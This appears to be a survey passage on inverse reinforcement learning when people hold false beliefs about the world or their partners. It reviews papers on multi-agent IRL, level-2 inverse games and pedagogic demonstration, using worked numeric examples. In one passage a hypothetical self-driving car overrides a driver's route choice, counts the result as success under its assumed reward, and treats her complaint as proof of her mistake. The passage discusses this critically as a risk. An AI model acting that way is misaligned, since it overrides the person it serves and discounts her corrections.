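If she believes the floor is slippery, trying to go right is worth 1 on average under either reward, so she behaves the same way whichever she has. But if the floor is firm, going right is worth 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. An observer who assumes she knows it is firm will infer that she likes going right, which is the opposite of the truth if she has the second reward.

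The second reward is peculiar, but an ordinary one can have the same effect when the stakes are high. Suppose overtaking a lorry on a bend is worth 1 to a driver and a crash is worth −10,000. She thinks the chance of a crash is 1 in 20,000, so overtaking seems to be worth 0.5 and she does it 62% of the time. The real chance is 1 in 5,000, only 0.015 percentage points higher, but it makes overtaking worth −1 to her. An observer who assumes she knows the real chance will conclude that a crash is worth −2,500 to her. A self-driving car that acts on this estimate will overtake, which she wouldn't want if she knew the odds.

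### Why the two analyses differ

The overtaking example doesn't contradict the bound that Hong and colleagues proved. The driver's false belief is tiny, but it changes her behaviour a great deal. Given her real reward and the true odds, she would overtake 27% of the time instead of 62%. The two analyses measure different things:

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the observer's model | How badly it predicts behaviour | Any error in the dynamics or discount factor |
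| Error in the reward | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how the rewards rank policies |
| Several rewards that fit equally well | Ruled out by assumption | Allowed |
| What the result covers | The average over possible records | Every possible reward |

Skalse and Abate object to the use of squared distance, and the table for the two buttons shows why. The error is larger when she underestimates her control (27.0) than when she believes the buttons are swapped (12.0), but only the second mistake would send her to the wrong place. The STARC distance is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Skalse and Abate also object that more than one reward usually fits the data, and that Hong and colleagues leave the log-concavity condition mostly unexamined.

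The pessimistic result also holds when errors are measured in behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model turns similar rewards into similar policies, as Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal choice do, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy may produce a very different inferred ranking. Someone who barely cares where she lands presses each button about half the time, so a slight change in her behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. We can't avoid this by considering only large rewards, because shaping can make a reward as large as we like without strengthening her preference.

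The most important difference is probably how many rewards the observer considers. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the observer had to find a single number, such as the value of the goal or the location of the pad, so it could not infer hidden loans or a dislike of moving in straight lines. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the observer knows enough about the reward in advance. For example, if only one transition has any reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm because it doesn't affect which policies are optimal. The restriction has to be correct, though, or it may rule out the real reward as well as the false ones.

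The pessimistic theorems also require a guarantee for every reward, so a single unusual pair is enough for a model to fail. Skalse and Abate explain how to restrict their framework to likely rewards, which would suit an observer with good reason to expect simple preferences. This restriction makes the slippery-floor example less worrying, but not the overtaking-driver example, because the driver's reward is ordinary. The optimistic result is also limited because, as Hong and colleagues point out, some new environments can magnify even a small error in the reward. An inferred reward that is nearly right may therefore still lead to bad behaviour elsewhere.

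### When the observer's own model of the world is wrong

The observer's model of the real environment may also be inaccurate. Skalse and Abate cite Viano and colleagues (2021), who studied IRL with the wrong environment dynamics and proposed an algorithm that is less affected by the error. Skalse and Abate recommend more work on such robust algorithms, and suggest combining IRL with other sources of data and checking learned rewards carefully before using them.

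Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, examine a similar problem for a learner that infers a reward from a person's choices between pairs of recorded episodes. The learner assumes that the person's log-odds of choosing the first episode equal the first's total reward minus the second's, as in soft-optimal choice. But it can't see everything that affects the reward, so it estimates the hidden part of each episode with a slightly wrong model of the dynamics.

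Suppose a person compares recordings of two drives and prefers the one with a detour because the direct road was blocked that day. If the learner's model assigns too low a probability to blocked roads, the learner will tend to infer that the person likes detours. More comparisons of the same kind will make it more confident in this mistaken inference.

Zolnouri and Cayci bound the error in the inferred reward by the sum of three terms. The first is statistical and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The second comes from the learner's wrong model and the third from a correction that keeps the calculation stable, and more comparisons don't directly reduce either. With their choice of correction, the last two terms together shrink roughly with the square root of the learner's average error about the hidden state, so halving them requires cutting that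 error to about a quarter.

Their proof requires that the learner's old mistakes about the hidden state fade quickly enough as new observations arrive. They acknowledge that this condition may be too strict for nearly deterministic worlds, which would include most road networks. They also assume that the person's preferences reflect a correct estimate of the hidden state, so the bound doesn't cover a person who misunderstands what she is watching.

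### What a correct model of a bias can add

Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knows what type of irrationality a person has can sometimes infer that person's reward better than if the person were optimal.

The gym shows how this is possible. As before, the membership costs 1 and exercise costs 16, but now the observer doesn't know how much the woman values the benefits. A patient person has γ = 0.9, and a naive hyperbolic discounter has k = 1:

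| Value of the benefits | Patient person | Naive discounter |
|---|---|---|
| Below 19 | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |
| 19 to 27 | Buys and exercises | Doesn't buy |
| 27 to 32 | Buys and exercises | Buys, then goes home |
| Above 32 | Buys and exercises | Buys and exercises |

The patient person's behaviour shows only whether she values the benefits at more than 19. The naive discounter's behaviour places their value in one of three ranges. If she buys a membership and doesn't use it, an observer who knows her bias can infer that she values the benefits at between 27 and 32, but an observer who wrongly thinks she is patient can't explain her behaviour with any value. If she doesn't buy a membership, the mistaken observer will conclude that she values the benefits at less than 19, when the real figure could be 26.

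### Mistaking a preference for a false belief

In most of these examples the observer treats a false belief as a preference. The opposite mistake is to attribute a false belief to someone who wants something else. This is especially harmful if a machine then "corrects" her actions, as in the method Reddy and colleagues tested.

Suppose the person at the buttons wants A and knows the wiring. If a machine wrongly models her as having the buttons backwards, it will reverse every press. She will then reach A only 26% of the time instead of 74%, which is worse than choosing by coin flip.

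When she really does have the buttons backwards, the same correction raises her chance of reaching the place she wants from 26% to 74%. The possible gain and the possible loss are therefore equal in this example. But a machine that steps in wrongly may have trouble detecting its mistake, so it may not be enough that a false belief is more likely than not.

One reason a wrong attribution can go unnoticed is that the system may judge its success by the reward it assumed. Suppose a driver takes the slow river road because she likes the view. A self-driving car that assumes she only wants to get home quickly could infer that she wrongly thinks the fast road is closed, and take the fast road for her. She then gets home sooner every evening, which counts as success under the assumed reward. If she complains, the car may treat the complaint as further evidence that she doesn't understand the roads.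 People with unusual tastes are most at risk, because their choices look most like mistakes to an observer who expects ordinary tastes.

The person may also adapt to the machine. After a few presses, the woman who wants A will notice that L now usually takes her to B, and she will start pressing R. If an experimenter then pays her to reach a particular place, her choices will show that she believes R leads to A. This belief will be true and will seem to confirm the machine's original theory about her, but only because the machine has reversed the buttons.

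## Other agents as part of the dynamics a person must predict

Once a machine starts reversing a woman's button presses, she has to predict its behaviour too. Suppose she knows the wiring of the two buttons and the machine reverses a fraction m of her presses. L then leads to A with probability 0.9 × (1 − m) + 0.1 × m, and the difference between this and the other button's probability of leading to A is 0.8 × (1 − 2m). If m is 1 and she thinks it is 0, she has the buttons' effects backwards, even though her beliefs about the wiring are true.

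Other people are also part of the dynamics a person must predict. The result of a driver's lane change depends on the drivers around her, and a cook in a shared kitchen needs to know whether someone else is watching the soup. Multi-agent IRL tries to infer what each person wants from a record of everyone's actions.

### Averaging over what the partner does

Suppose a partner chooses an action b at the same moment as the woman chooses a. The joint dynamics, T(s′ | s, a, b), depend on both actions. She doesn't know b in advance, so she has to average over what she expects him to do:

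T_eff(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

Here μ is her partner model, the probability she gives to each of his actions in each state. If μ matches his real policy, T_eff is the real dynamics of her problem. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses this average with the partners' real policies. If μ is wrong, T_eff is a false internal dynamics model, even if she knows exactly what every pair of actions leads to.

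The rest of her problem is then the same as for one person. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021), a survey of how economists model competing firms, notes that a firm with given beliefs about its rivals faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem. Her reward may also depend on her partner's action, as in a collision. We can handle this by counting his action as part of the next state, s′.

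A false partner model is a narrower explanation than a false belief about dynamics. With 100 states and four actions for each agent, a partner model has 300 free parameters, far fewer than a full table of beliefs about transitions. Like the action-intent prior of Reddy and colleagues, it limits the person's expectations to outcomes that could really happen, in this case because some action by the partner would produce them.

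### Two lanes

Two drivers are approaching a point where the road divides into two lanes, and neither can see which lane the other is choosing. If they choose the same lane, they collide, which costs the woman 2. Write q for her believed chance that her partner takes lane 1, and d for how much she likes lane 1 for its own sake. Lane 1 is then worth d − 2q to her, and lane 2 is worth −2(1 − q). Under the soft-optimal policy, the difference is her log-odds of taking lane 1:

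log-odds of lane 1 = 2(1 − 2q) + d

If she takes lane 2 80% of the time, the log-odds are −1.386. Many combinations of belief and taste give this number:

| Believed chance that he takes lane 1 | Her taste for lane 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3.39 |
| 0.2 | −2.59 |
| 0.5 | −1.39 |
| 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 |

In the third row, she has no idea what he will do and prefers lane 2. In the fourth, she doesn't care which lane she uses but thinks he will probably be in lane 1. In the last row, she prefers lane 1 but usually avoids it because she is sure he will be there.

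Watching her on an empty road would help, because her choice there depends only on her taste. She would take lane 2 in 80% of cases under the third row but in only half under the fourth.

Raising the penalty for a collision to 4 may not distinguish the driver in the third row from the driver in the fourth. If their beliefs stay the same, as they would if the hazard were a pothole, the driver in the third row still takes lane 2 80% of the time, while the driver in the fourth row takes it 94% of the time. But the partner also has more to lose now, so the driver in the fourth row may expect him to drive differently. If her believed chance that he takes lane 1 falls from 85% to 67%, she will still take lane 2 80% of the time, and the observer will wrongly conclude that she likes lane 2.

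### Partners who react

Unlike a pothole, a partner may respond to how the woman drives and to what he thinks she is about to do. The formula for T_eff assumes that his policy depends only on the current state. If he drives differently because she cut in front of him yesterday, the state has to include that event. Aguirregabiria and colleagues explain that when firms have lasting private information, all of a rival's past actions may be relevant, and even simple versions of the problem become intractable without further restrictions.

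Her model of her partner may also change as she watches him. In the most general model that Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe, a firm has beliefs at each date about what its rivals will do at every later date, and it may revise all of these beliefs at the next date. An observer who averages over a long record of her behaviour may therefore attribute to her a belief she never held.

A person's prediction of someone else also depends on what she thinks that person expects of her, and so on without end. Level-k models stop this regress by assumption. A type-0 player behaves in some arbitrary way, a type-1 player believes everyone else is type 0, a type-2 player believes everyone else is type 1, and so on. Suppose type-0 drivers take lane 1 with probability 0.85 and the other types have no preference between the lanes. A type-1 driver then takes lane 2 with probability 0.80. A type-2 driver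 expects this and takes lane 1 with probability 0.77. Aguirregabiria and colleagues point out that such models allow only a few types and don't include correct beliefs as a special case. In the versions for repeated decisions, a firm's type never changes, so it can't learn that it has misjudged its rivals.

### Assuming that everyone predicts everyone correctly

The more common solution is to assume equilibrium, which is the multi-agent version of rational expectations. *On the iterated estimation of dynamic discrete choice games* (2018) gives the standard definition of a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which every player has rational beliefs about the others, chooses the best strategy given those beliefs, and bases each decision only on the current state. In a quantal response equilibrium, the players are only soft-optimal, but each still responds to what the others actually do.

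*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) uses this softer version. Its algorithm learns a value for each agent's actions, averaged over the other agents' policies, and then searches for rewards consistent with those values. To save computation, it estimates future value from the next state recorded in the demonstrations. Like the model-free methods for one person, it therefore uses what the partner did in place of what the person expected the partner to do.

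Suppose neither driver has a taste for either lane, and each believes the other will take lane 1 85% of the time. Both take lane 2 80% of the time, so they collide on 68% of trips. An observer who assumes equilibrium sees that each partner takes lane 1 only 20% of the time and sets q to 0.2. The inferred taste for lane 1 is then −2.59. Since a collision lowers a driver's reward by only 2, the observer concludes that both drivers like lane 2 enough to accept a guaranteed collision to use it.

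This observer assumes the drivers already know how each other behaves, and so will also wrongly predict that telling them changes nothing. A driver who learns that her partner takes lane 2 on 80% of trips will switch to lane 1 on 77% of trips. If the observer tells only her, there will be fewer collisions. If both drivers learn the truth about each other's past behaviour and expect it to continue, both will switch, which makes their expectations false, and they will collide on 64% of trips.

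A false belief about a partner can also hide how much someone values cooperation. Haynam and colleagues tested their algorithm on a grid game called Gems, in which two players collect gems of their own colour, worth 1 each. Purple gems are worth 6, but players can collect them only by standing on purple gems at the same moment. Suppose a player must choose between taking a gem of her own colour and waiting on a purple one, and thinks her partner has a 10% chance of joining her. Waiting seems worth 0.6, so she takes her own gem. If the chance is really 50%, an observer who assumes equilibrium will conclude that a purple gem is worth less than 2 to her.

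But if he has the same doubts about her, neither goes to the purple gems, and each is right to expect the other not to come. Their beliefs are then in equilibrium, but the observer learns nothing about how much they value a purple gem, because a player who waits there alone gets nothing, whatever the gem is worth.

There may also be more than one equilibrium. Villin and Dimitrakakis say that quantal response equilibria are unique for a given reward, but this fails in the two-lane game when a collision reduces each driver's reward by 4 and neither driver prefers one lane to the other. In one equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. In another, the woman takes lane 1 98% of the time and her partner takes lane 2 98% of the time, and in the third they do the reverse. If the drivers come from different towns, and in each town the sensible convention was to take lane 2 because the other driver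 keeps to lane 1, they will both usually take lane 2 and will collide on 96% of trips.

Changing partners can help to identify rewards, for the same reason that changing the environment does with a single person. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if the observer sees each agent in two groups whose members behave differently enough, the observer can identify the agents' own rewards up to a constant. For example, three people playing a two-player game can form three pairs, so each person appears in two. Villin and Dimitrakakis developed this method to separate what a person wants for herself from how much she cares about others, since a driver may also keep out of lane 1 because she knows her partner likes that lane. But they assume that the agents know each other's rewards, which they consider reasonable for people who are familiar with each other. Someone who has just changed partners may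 need time to learn the new partner's rewards.

### Two cars that want the same lane

Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, drop the assumption that the agents know each other's goals. They call earlier methods level-1, because those methods infer only what each agent wants. Their level-2 method also infers what each agent thinks the others want. (These levels count what the observer infers, so they aren't the types of the level-k models.)

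The main example simulates two cars on a road with two lanes, each 2 metres wide. Each driver wants to reach a target lane at a certain speed without accelerating hard, and has to stay at least 2 metres from the other car. A level-1 observer infers two numbers, the cars' target positions across the road. A level-2 observer infers four, because it also estimates the target that each driver attributes to the other.

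The algorithm starts from a guess at the four numbers. For each driver, it solves the game the driver thinks they are playing, which gives a plan for both cars, and keeps only the part for the driver's own car. It combines the two parts and compares them with the recorded positions. It then calculates how a small change in each number would affect the mismatch, changes the numbers to reduce it, and repeats. The calculation uses the conditions that an equilibrium must satisfy, so the game doesn't have to be solved again for every possible change. The algorithm can also work on each driver separately, since each plans alone.

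In the experiment, both drivers wanted the upper lane. One was already in it and the other started in the lower lane. When each knew the other's target, the second driver changed lanes safely. Khan and colleagues then ran 64 simulations, varying what each driver believed about the other's target. When these beliefs were moderately wrong, the second driver could still change lanes, though sometimes aggressively. Larger errors often produced a deadlock in which both drivers were too cautious to complete the manoeuvre, though in some intermediate cases the deadlock eventually cleared.

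To an outsider, a deadlock looks as if both drivers are content where they are. Khan and colleagues applied both methods to a deadlock that eventually cleared, using noisy position data in windows of 1.5 seconds. At first, both methods placed the drivers' targets near the middle of the road. The level-2 method also inferred that each driver thought the other was aiming for the middle, which explained the deadlock but was wrong. When the second car began to change lanes, the method quickly identified what its driver believed about the first car. Its estimate of the first driver's belief correctly showed that he thought the other driver preferred the lower lane, but never quite reached the true value, because his belief no longer affected his driving once the cars had separated.

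Both methods eventually found that both drivers wanted the upper lane. The level-1 method was therefore wrong about their goals only during the deadlock, but it never identified what caused the deadlock. The cause could matter to a city regulator, one of the users Khan and colleagues have in mind, because clearer signalling might help drivers who misread each other but not drivers who don't want to change lanes.

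The wrong early explanation reflects a general difficulty. Khan and colleagues prove that the mismatch isn't a convex function of the unknown numbers, even in simple games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In their example, one guess has a mismatch of 0.06 and another has 0.60, but the guess halfway between them has 0.40, which is more than the average of 0.33. An algorithm that only takes steps that reduce the mismatch may therefore stop at an explanation that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall. They leave weighing several competing explanations at once to future work.

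The researchers also compared the methods on simple two-player games of three steps. As the players' beliefs about each other diverged, the level-1 method's predictions became much worse than the level-2 method's. This follows partly from how the methods are defined, because level-2 inference includes level-1 inference as a special case, so its best explanation can never fit worse. A better fit is therefore weak evidence that real drivers have misjudged each other. The belief recovered in the lane-change simulation is better evidence for the method, because the researchers knew its true value.

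The drivers in this model are also less aware of each other's ignorance than real drivers would be. Each solves a game in which both drivers know both targets, so a driver who is wrong about the other's target still assumes that he knows hers. She may then wait for him to make room when he doesn't know that she wants to move over.

### Working out a teammate's goals during the task

People who have never worked together usually learn what to expect from each other as they go along. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, model this learning before they infer any rewards. They give the observer a short list of baseline profiles, which are reward functions a teammate might have. In the first phase, the observer goes through the record and uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each profile would have seemed at each step.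 If a teammate does something that a rescuer would do 60% of the time and an explorer 20% of the time, even odds between the two profiles become 75% for the rescuer, and a second such action raises this to 90%.

In the second phase, the observer runs ordinary IRL for each person separately, simulating that person's teammates according to the probabilities he or she would have assigned to their profiles at each step. The person's partner model, and therefore the effective dynamics, can change from step to step.

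The researchers tested the method on a simulated search-and-rescue task. A Medic could search for victims, treat them, wait and call for help, while an Explorer could only move, search and help to evacuate. Evacuating a victim required both agents to be in the same place at the same time. The researchers recorded 16 runs of 25 steps in which the two agents knew each other's rewards, and then tried four models of the teammate. In two, the observer assumed a fixed profile for the teammate, either the true reward or its exact opposite. In the other two, the observer updated its beliefs over three possible profiles. One set contained the true reward, its opposite and a teammate with no goals. The other left out the true reward and contained a teammate with no goals, one who cared only about the task, and one who cared only about social aspects such as answering calls.

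When the observer assumed that each agent expected a teammate with opposite goals, the inferred rewards never converged. The agents were relying on each other, so the observer was trying to explain cooperation between agents it assumed were expecting sabotage. The failure to converge is some evidence that the partner model is wrong. The observer has no such evidence in the two-lane example, because every value of q between 0 and 1 is consistent with some taste.

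The other three partner models led to stable rewards. Wu and colleagues describe the weights they recovered with updating as very close to those they recovered with the true partner model, but this is more accurate for the Medic than for the Explorer:

| What the observer assumed the Explorer believed about the Medic | Going to a call for help | Searching | Evacuating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Medic's true reward | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
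| Updating, with the true reward on the list | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Updating, without the true reward on the list | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| *The Explorer's real weights* | *0.25* | *0.25* | *0.50* |

In the first row the Explorer's main motive is evacuating victims, in the second it is answering calls, and in the third it is searching. All three rewards reproduced the Explorer's behaviour fairly well. The researchers compared the number of times the Explorer did each thing with the record. The differences totalled 3.1, 2.1 and 1.3 for the three rewards and 2.3 for a new simulation with the real reward, so an observer could not have told from the fit which motive was right.

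Some of the error remains even with the true partner model. In that case, the method gave the Medic a weight of 0.25 for evacuating victims and 0.27 for waiting, when the real weights were 0.63 and 0.03. The Medic often has to wait for the Explorer before they can evacuate anyone, so it is hard to tell a reward for waiting from a reward for evacuating.

In a final test, the simulated agents didn't know each other's rewards and learned about each other during the task. The inferred rewards again led to behaviour close to the recorded behaviour, but the researchers don't report the weights for this test.

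The first phase computes what a careful Bayesian would have concluded about the teammate. If an Explorer mistakes every pause by the Medic for laziness, the method will overestimate the accuracy of her partner model and attribute the effects of her error to her reward. Wu and colleagues find that the choice of profiles is crucial and want a better way to create them. They suggest adding each inferred reward to the list of profiles and rerunning the method until the results stop changing. They also propose testing it on data from people, since all their agents were simulated.

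### Firms that misjudge their rivals

Economists have used real decisions to estimate false beliefs about how other agents will act. Firms often have to guess what their rivals will do, and Aguirregabiria and colleagues report that biased beliefs are more likely in new markets and after a change of regulation. They cite studies of American telecommunications and British electricity after deregulation, and of the early years of fast food in Britain and China.

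Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium*, show how to estimate what firms gain from their choices and what they believe about their rivals. They rely on two assumptions. The first is an exclusion restriction, meaning that some observable variable changes what the rival is likely to do but does not directly affect the firm's own profit. The second is that the analyst knows the firm's beliefs for two values of that variable.

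A turn signal can play this role in the two-lane example. Suppose the woman believes that her partner takes lane 1 90% of the time when he signals lane 1 and 10% of the time when he signals lane 2. The observer knows this but doesn't know what she expects when he gives no signal, how much she minds a collision, or whether she likes one lane better. The table shows how often she takes lane 1 under the two explanations from before:

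| His signal | She has no taste for either lane | She prefers lane 2 by 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Lane 1 | 17% | 5% |
| Lane 2 | 83% | 55% |
| None | 20% | 20% |

In the first column, the log-odds in the first two rows are −1.6 and 1.6, a difference of 3.2. Her believed chance that he takes lane 1 differs by 0.8 between these rows, and the formula doubles this difference, so the penalty for a collision is 3.2 / 1.6 = 2. The two log-odds average zero, so she has no taste for either lane. The observer can then use the third row to find her remaining belief, an 85% chance that an unsignalled partner takes lane 1. In the second column, the same steps give a penalty of 2, a taste of −1.39 and a belief of 50%.

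With the exclusion restriction, the observer can also test whether her beliefs are correct. Suppose that without a signal her partner really takes lane 1 half the time, and that his signals are as reliable as she thinks. If all her beliefs are correct, her log-odds in the third row must lie halfway between the other two. They do in the second column, where the midpoint of −2.99 and 0.21 is −1.39. In the first column the midpoint is zero, so she would take lane 1 half the time if her beliefs were correct. She takes it only 20% of the time, so the observer can reject the assumption that they are.

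Aguirregabiria and Magesan applied their method to decisions about where to open stores. According to Aguirregabiria and colleagues, the firms were McDonald's and Burger King in the UK. The observable fact was the rival's network of stores in the previous year, which Aguirregabiria and Magesan assume has no direct effect on a firm's profit this year. The firm's own past network does have a direct effect, because opening a store involves costs that the firm can't recover and that depend on whether it has other stores nearby. For the known beliefs, they assume that firms predict their rival correctly in markets close to the rival's existing stores. They leave beliefs free in more distant markets that are still unexplored. They found significant evidence of biased beliefs.

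The second assumption is harder to defend, since a firm could also misjudge its rival close to the rival's existing stores. In an earlier version of the paper, Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2012) say that the known beliefs could instead come from asking the players what they expect. If the beliefs treated as known are wrong, the error affects everything inferred from them. Suppose the woman only half trusts the signals, so that she believes 70% and 30% instead of 90% and 10%, and has no taste for either lane. Her log-odds are then −0.8 and 0.8, and an observer who assumes 90% and 10% infers that a collision lowers her reward by 1 instead of 2. If she still thinks an unsignalled partner takes lane 1 85% of the time, this observer will calculate that belief as 120%, which is impossible and so reveals the mistake. But if she believes 50%, the observer sees no sign of the mistake. Her three log-odds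 are evenly spaced, so she also passes the test for correct beliefs.

Aguirregabiria and Magesan found the same kind of error in the store data. When they assumed that both firms predicted each other correctly, their estimate of how much competition affects profits was substantially closer to zero. A firm that doesn't expect its rival to open nearby has no reason to stay away, and an analyst who assumes the firm did expect the rival will conclude that competition has little effect on its profits.

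## How a machine partner should treat a person's wrong expectations

An analyst with old records of shop openings or car journeys can only infer what people expected of each other. A machine that shares a task with a person can also behave as she expects, make itself easier to predict, or try to change her expectations. To do any of this well, it needs some idea of what she expects.

### What people think a machine is trying to do

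In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) describe a person and an AI agent who need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire. They can't talk, but they can see each other move. The person is closer to the hydrant. If the agent assumes she will go there whatever it does, it will make the long trip to the extinguisher. If it heads for the hydrant instead, she may notice and fetch the extinguisher, which is quicker overall.

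Their model of what she believes has two layers. The lower layer is a neural network, trained on people's recorded moves, that predicts how someone heads for a given goal while ignoring everyone else. The upper layer assumes that she interprets the agent's moves as if it behaved like such a person, and that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, as in the search-and-rescue model:

belief in goal g ∝ prior belief in g × π(a_1 | s_1, g) × … × π(a_t | s_t, g)

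The ordinary level-1 model is similar but assumes that the other player takes the best route, though people often don't. In recorded games on an 8×8 grid, the shortest route predicted 44.6% of the moves held out of training, while the network predicted 79.0%.

To test the belief model, the researchers showed 200 participants the moves of another agent and asked which of two goals it was heading for. Participants answered correctly 59.37% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The belief model matched their answers 57.64% of the time, and the ordinary level-1 model 49.77%. Always predicting the correct answer would have matched 59.37% of them. The belief model therefore predicts people's answers better than the level-1 model does, but it is still a poor guide to what a particular person thinks.

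Yu and colleagues then tried to make the agents' goals easier to infer by giving them a bonus during training for moves that would lead the belief model to the right goal. They showed the agents' moves to 300 new participants, who identified the goal about 55% to 60% of the time for agents trained without the bonus and significantly more often for agents trained with it. Accuracy was highest when the bonus was based on the assumption that people expect human-like routes instead of perfect ones.

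In the main experiment, 400 participants each played 30 games with one of five AI agents. Each player could reach a star or a triangle, and the pair scored if both reached the same shape. The best agent had trained with simulated partners who inferred its goal from its moves. It did significantly better than an agent whose simulated partners ignored it. In one layout, the best agent moved up at once to indicate the star, and 10 of 12 participants also went to the star. An agent that had trained only with itself moved down, which didn't indicate either shape, and 5 of 13 participants matched its goal.

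Allowing for a person's beliefs can also lower performance if she doesn't form any. In simulations with partners who inferred the agent's goal, the best agent scored 0.77, and the agent that expected partners to ignore it scored 0.66. With partners who did ignore it, the scores were 0.58 and 0.63. The success with real people suggests that many watched the agent and responded, though they may have used a simpler method than Bayes' rule. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method treats people's beliefs and behaviour as stable, though both may change as people get used to an AI partner.

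### Learning what someone wants by changing what she faces

A person's partner is part of the dynamics she has to predict, so a machine partner can change those dynamics by changing its own policy. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021) use this to find out what she wants. In their main example, a person steers a cart through a 7×7 grid of rooms to collect three prizes worth 1, 2 and 3. A helper doesn't know where the prizes are but can unlock two doors at each step. It creates a maze by choosing which doors to unlock in each room, and her route through the maze is evidence about the prizes.

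Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the person responds optimally and the helper can create any transition probabilities it likes, there is a helper policy for which her response reveals the reward completely, apart from its scale and an added constant. For example, suppose the helper offers her a choice between a guaranteed route to a middling room and a corridor that leads to her favourite room with probability p and to her least favourite otherwise. By varying p, the helper can find out how much she values the middling room. If she switches to the corridor when p passes two thirds, the middling room's reward is two thirds of the way from that of her least favourite room to that of her favourite. Kleine Büning and colleagues call the assumption about transition probabilities very strong, and a helper that can only unlock doors doesn't satisfy it.

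Their practical algorithm keeps every reward consistent with her past responses, picks one, acts optimally for it and observes her response. If her response contradicts that reward, the algorithm discards it. They prove that the average loss shrinks to zero as long as her responses can contradict any reward that leads to bad cooperation. This version requires the helper to see her whole policy after each episode.

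They also tested a version that observes only her moves and allows for noise in her choices. In both versions, watching her in new mazes helped the learner far more than watching her repeatedly in the same one. All the partners were simulated.

The method assumes that the person's model of the helper is correct. At the start of each episode, the helper commits to a policy, and the person sees it before choosing her own. She also knows how the two players' actions affect the world. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave the case where she sees only the helper's actions for later work.

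Suppose a person values the room to the east at 2 and the room to the west at 1. With both doors unlocked, she goes east 73% of the time. The helper then starts unlocking the east door only half the time, and she gets nothing if she tries it when it's locked. If she knows this, trying the east door is worth 1 to her on average, so she goes each way half the time. If she doesn't know, she still goes east 73% of the time, and a helper that assumes she knows will conclude that the east room is worth 4 to her. The conflict with its earlier estimate of 2 could alert the helper to her mistake, but only if it allows for her having misunderstood its policy.

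### Detours meant to teach

A person may also change her behaviour because she knows a machine is learning from it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. In this game, she has a reason to teach the robot as well as do the task.

Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first published in 2016, model this as reasoning about an observer. The demonstrator works out how someone who was only doing the task would behave under each possible reward. She then works out what an observer would infer from each route, and favours routes that point to the right reward:

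P_showing(route | reward) = P_observing(reward | route)^α / Σ_routes P_observing(reward | route)^α

The number α measures how hard a person tries to be informative. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether it may cross a lawn. If crossing is allowed, someone who is only doing the task crosses the lawn half the time and takes the path half the time. If crossing is forbidden, she always takes the path. An observer who starts with even odds will be certain that crossing is allowed after seeing her cross, but will give this only a one in three chance after seeing her take the path. With α at 2, these probabilities are squared to give the two routes weights of 1 and 1/9, so a person who wants to show that crossing is allowed crosses the lawn 90% of the time.

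The formula doesn't penalize longer routes, so she may also wander on the lawn to make the point. An observer who assumes she is only trying to reach the other side has to conclude that she made a mistake or that she likes walking on grass.

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two experiments with 60 participants each. In the first, participants moved to one of three goals on a grid, either just to reach it or to show a partner where the reward was. For two of the goals, one direction of approach was more informative than the other. Participants who were showing a partner used the more informative direction in an average of 1.82 of three rounds for each of these goals, compared with 1.05 for participants who were just reaching the goal.

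The second experiment used coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, and reaching the goal earned 10. Participants who were showing the task to a learner also earned whatever points the learner made after watching them. They walked over a greater variety of safe colours and often went back and forth. On average, they returned to already visited squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for those who were only doing the task. The two groups won about the same number of points. Since extra steps on safe tiles lost no points, we can't tell how many points people would give up to teach.

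Even with these detours, a standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards better from showing than from doing, although it modelled everyone as only doing the task. But Ho and colleagues had restricted the algorithm so that no coloured tile could have a positive reward. It therefore couldn't infer that people liked the tiles they kept returning to, which is the most obvious wrong explanation of a loop.

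*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows that it is risky for a robot to assume that people are teaching it, even though we might expect the assumption to help it learn more. Suppose the lawn is fine, but a person who is only doing the task happens to take the path. A robot that doesn't expect her to teach still gives a 33% chance that the lawn is fine. A robot that does expect it, with α at 2, infers that she would have crossed the lawn if it were fine, and lowers the chance to 9%.

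"Literal or Pedagogic Human?" proves that, in any game where both players have the same payoff, a robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching it never does better than one that wrongly assumes she isn't. The proof has two steps. First, a robot that doesn't expect teaching does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, because a teacher by definition improves its results. Second, with a non-teacher, that robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because it has the right model of her.

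When Milli and Dragan used the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the robot that didn't, even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that only 70% of those people fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. In simulation, this mixture reduced the robot's accuracy to 90%, but it still did better than the other robot, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

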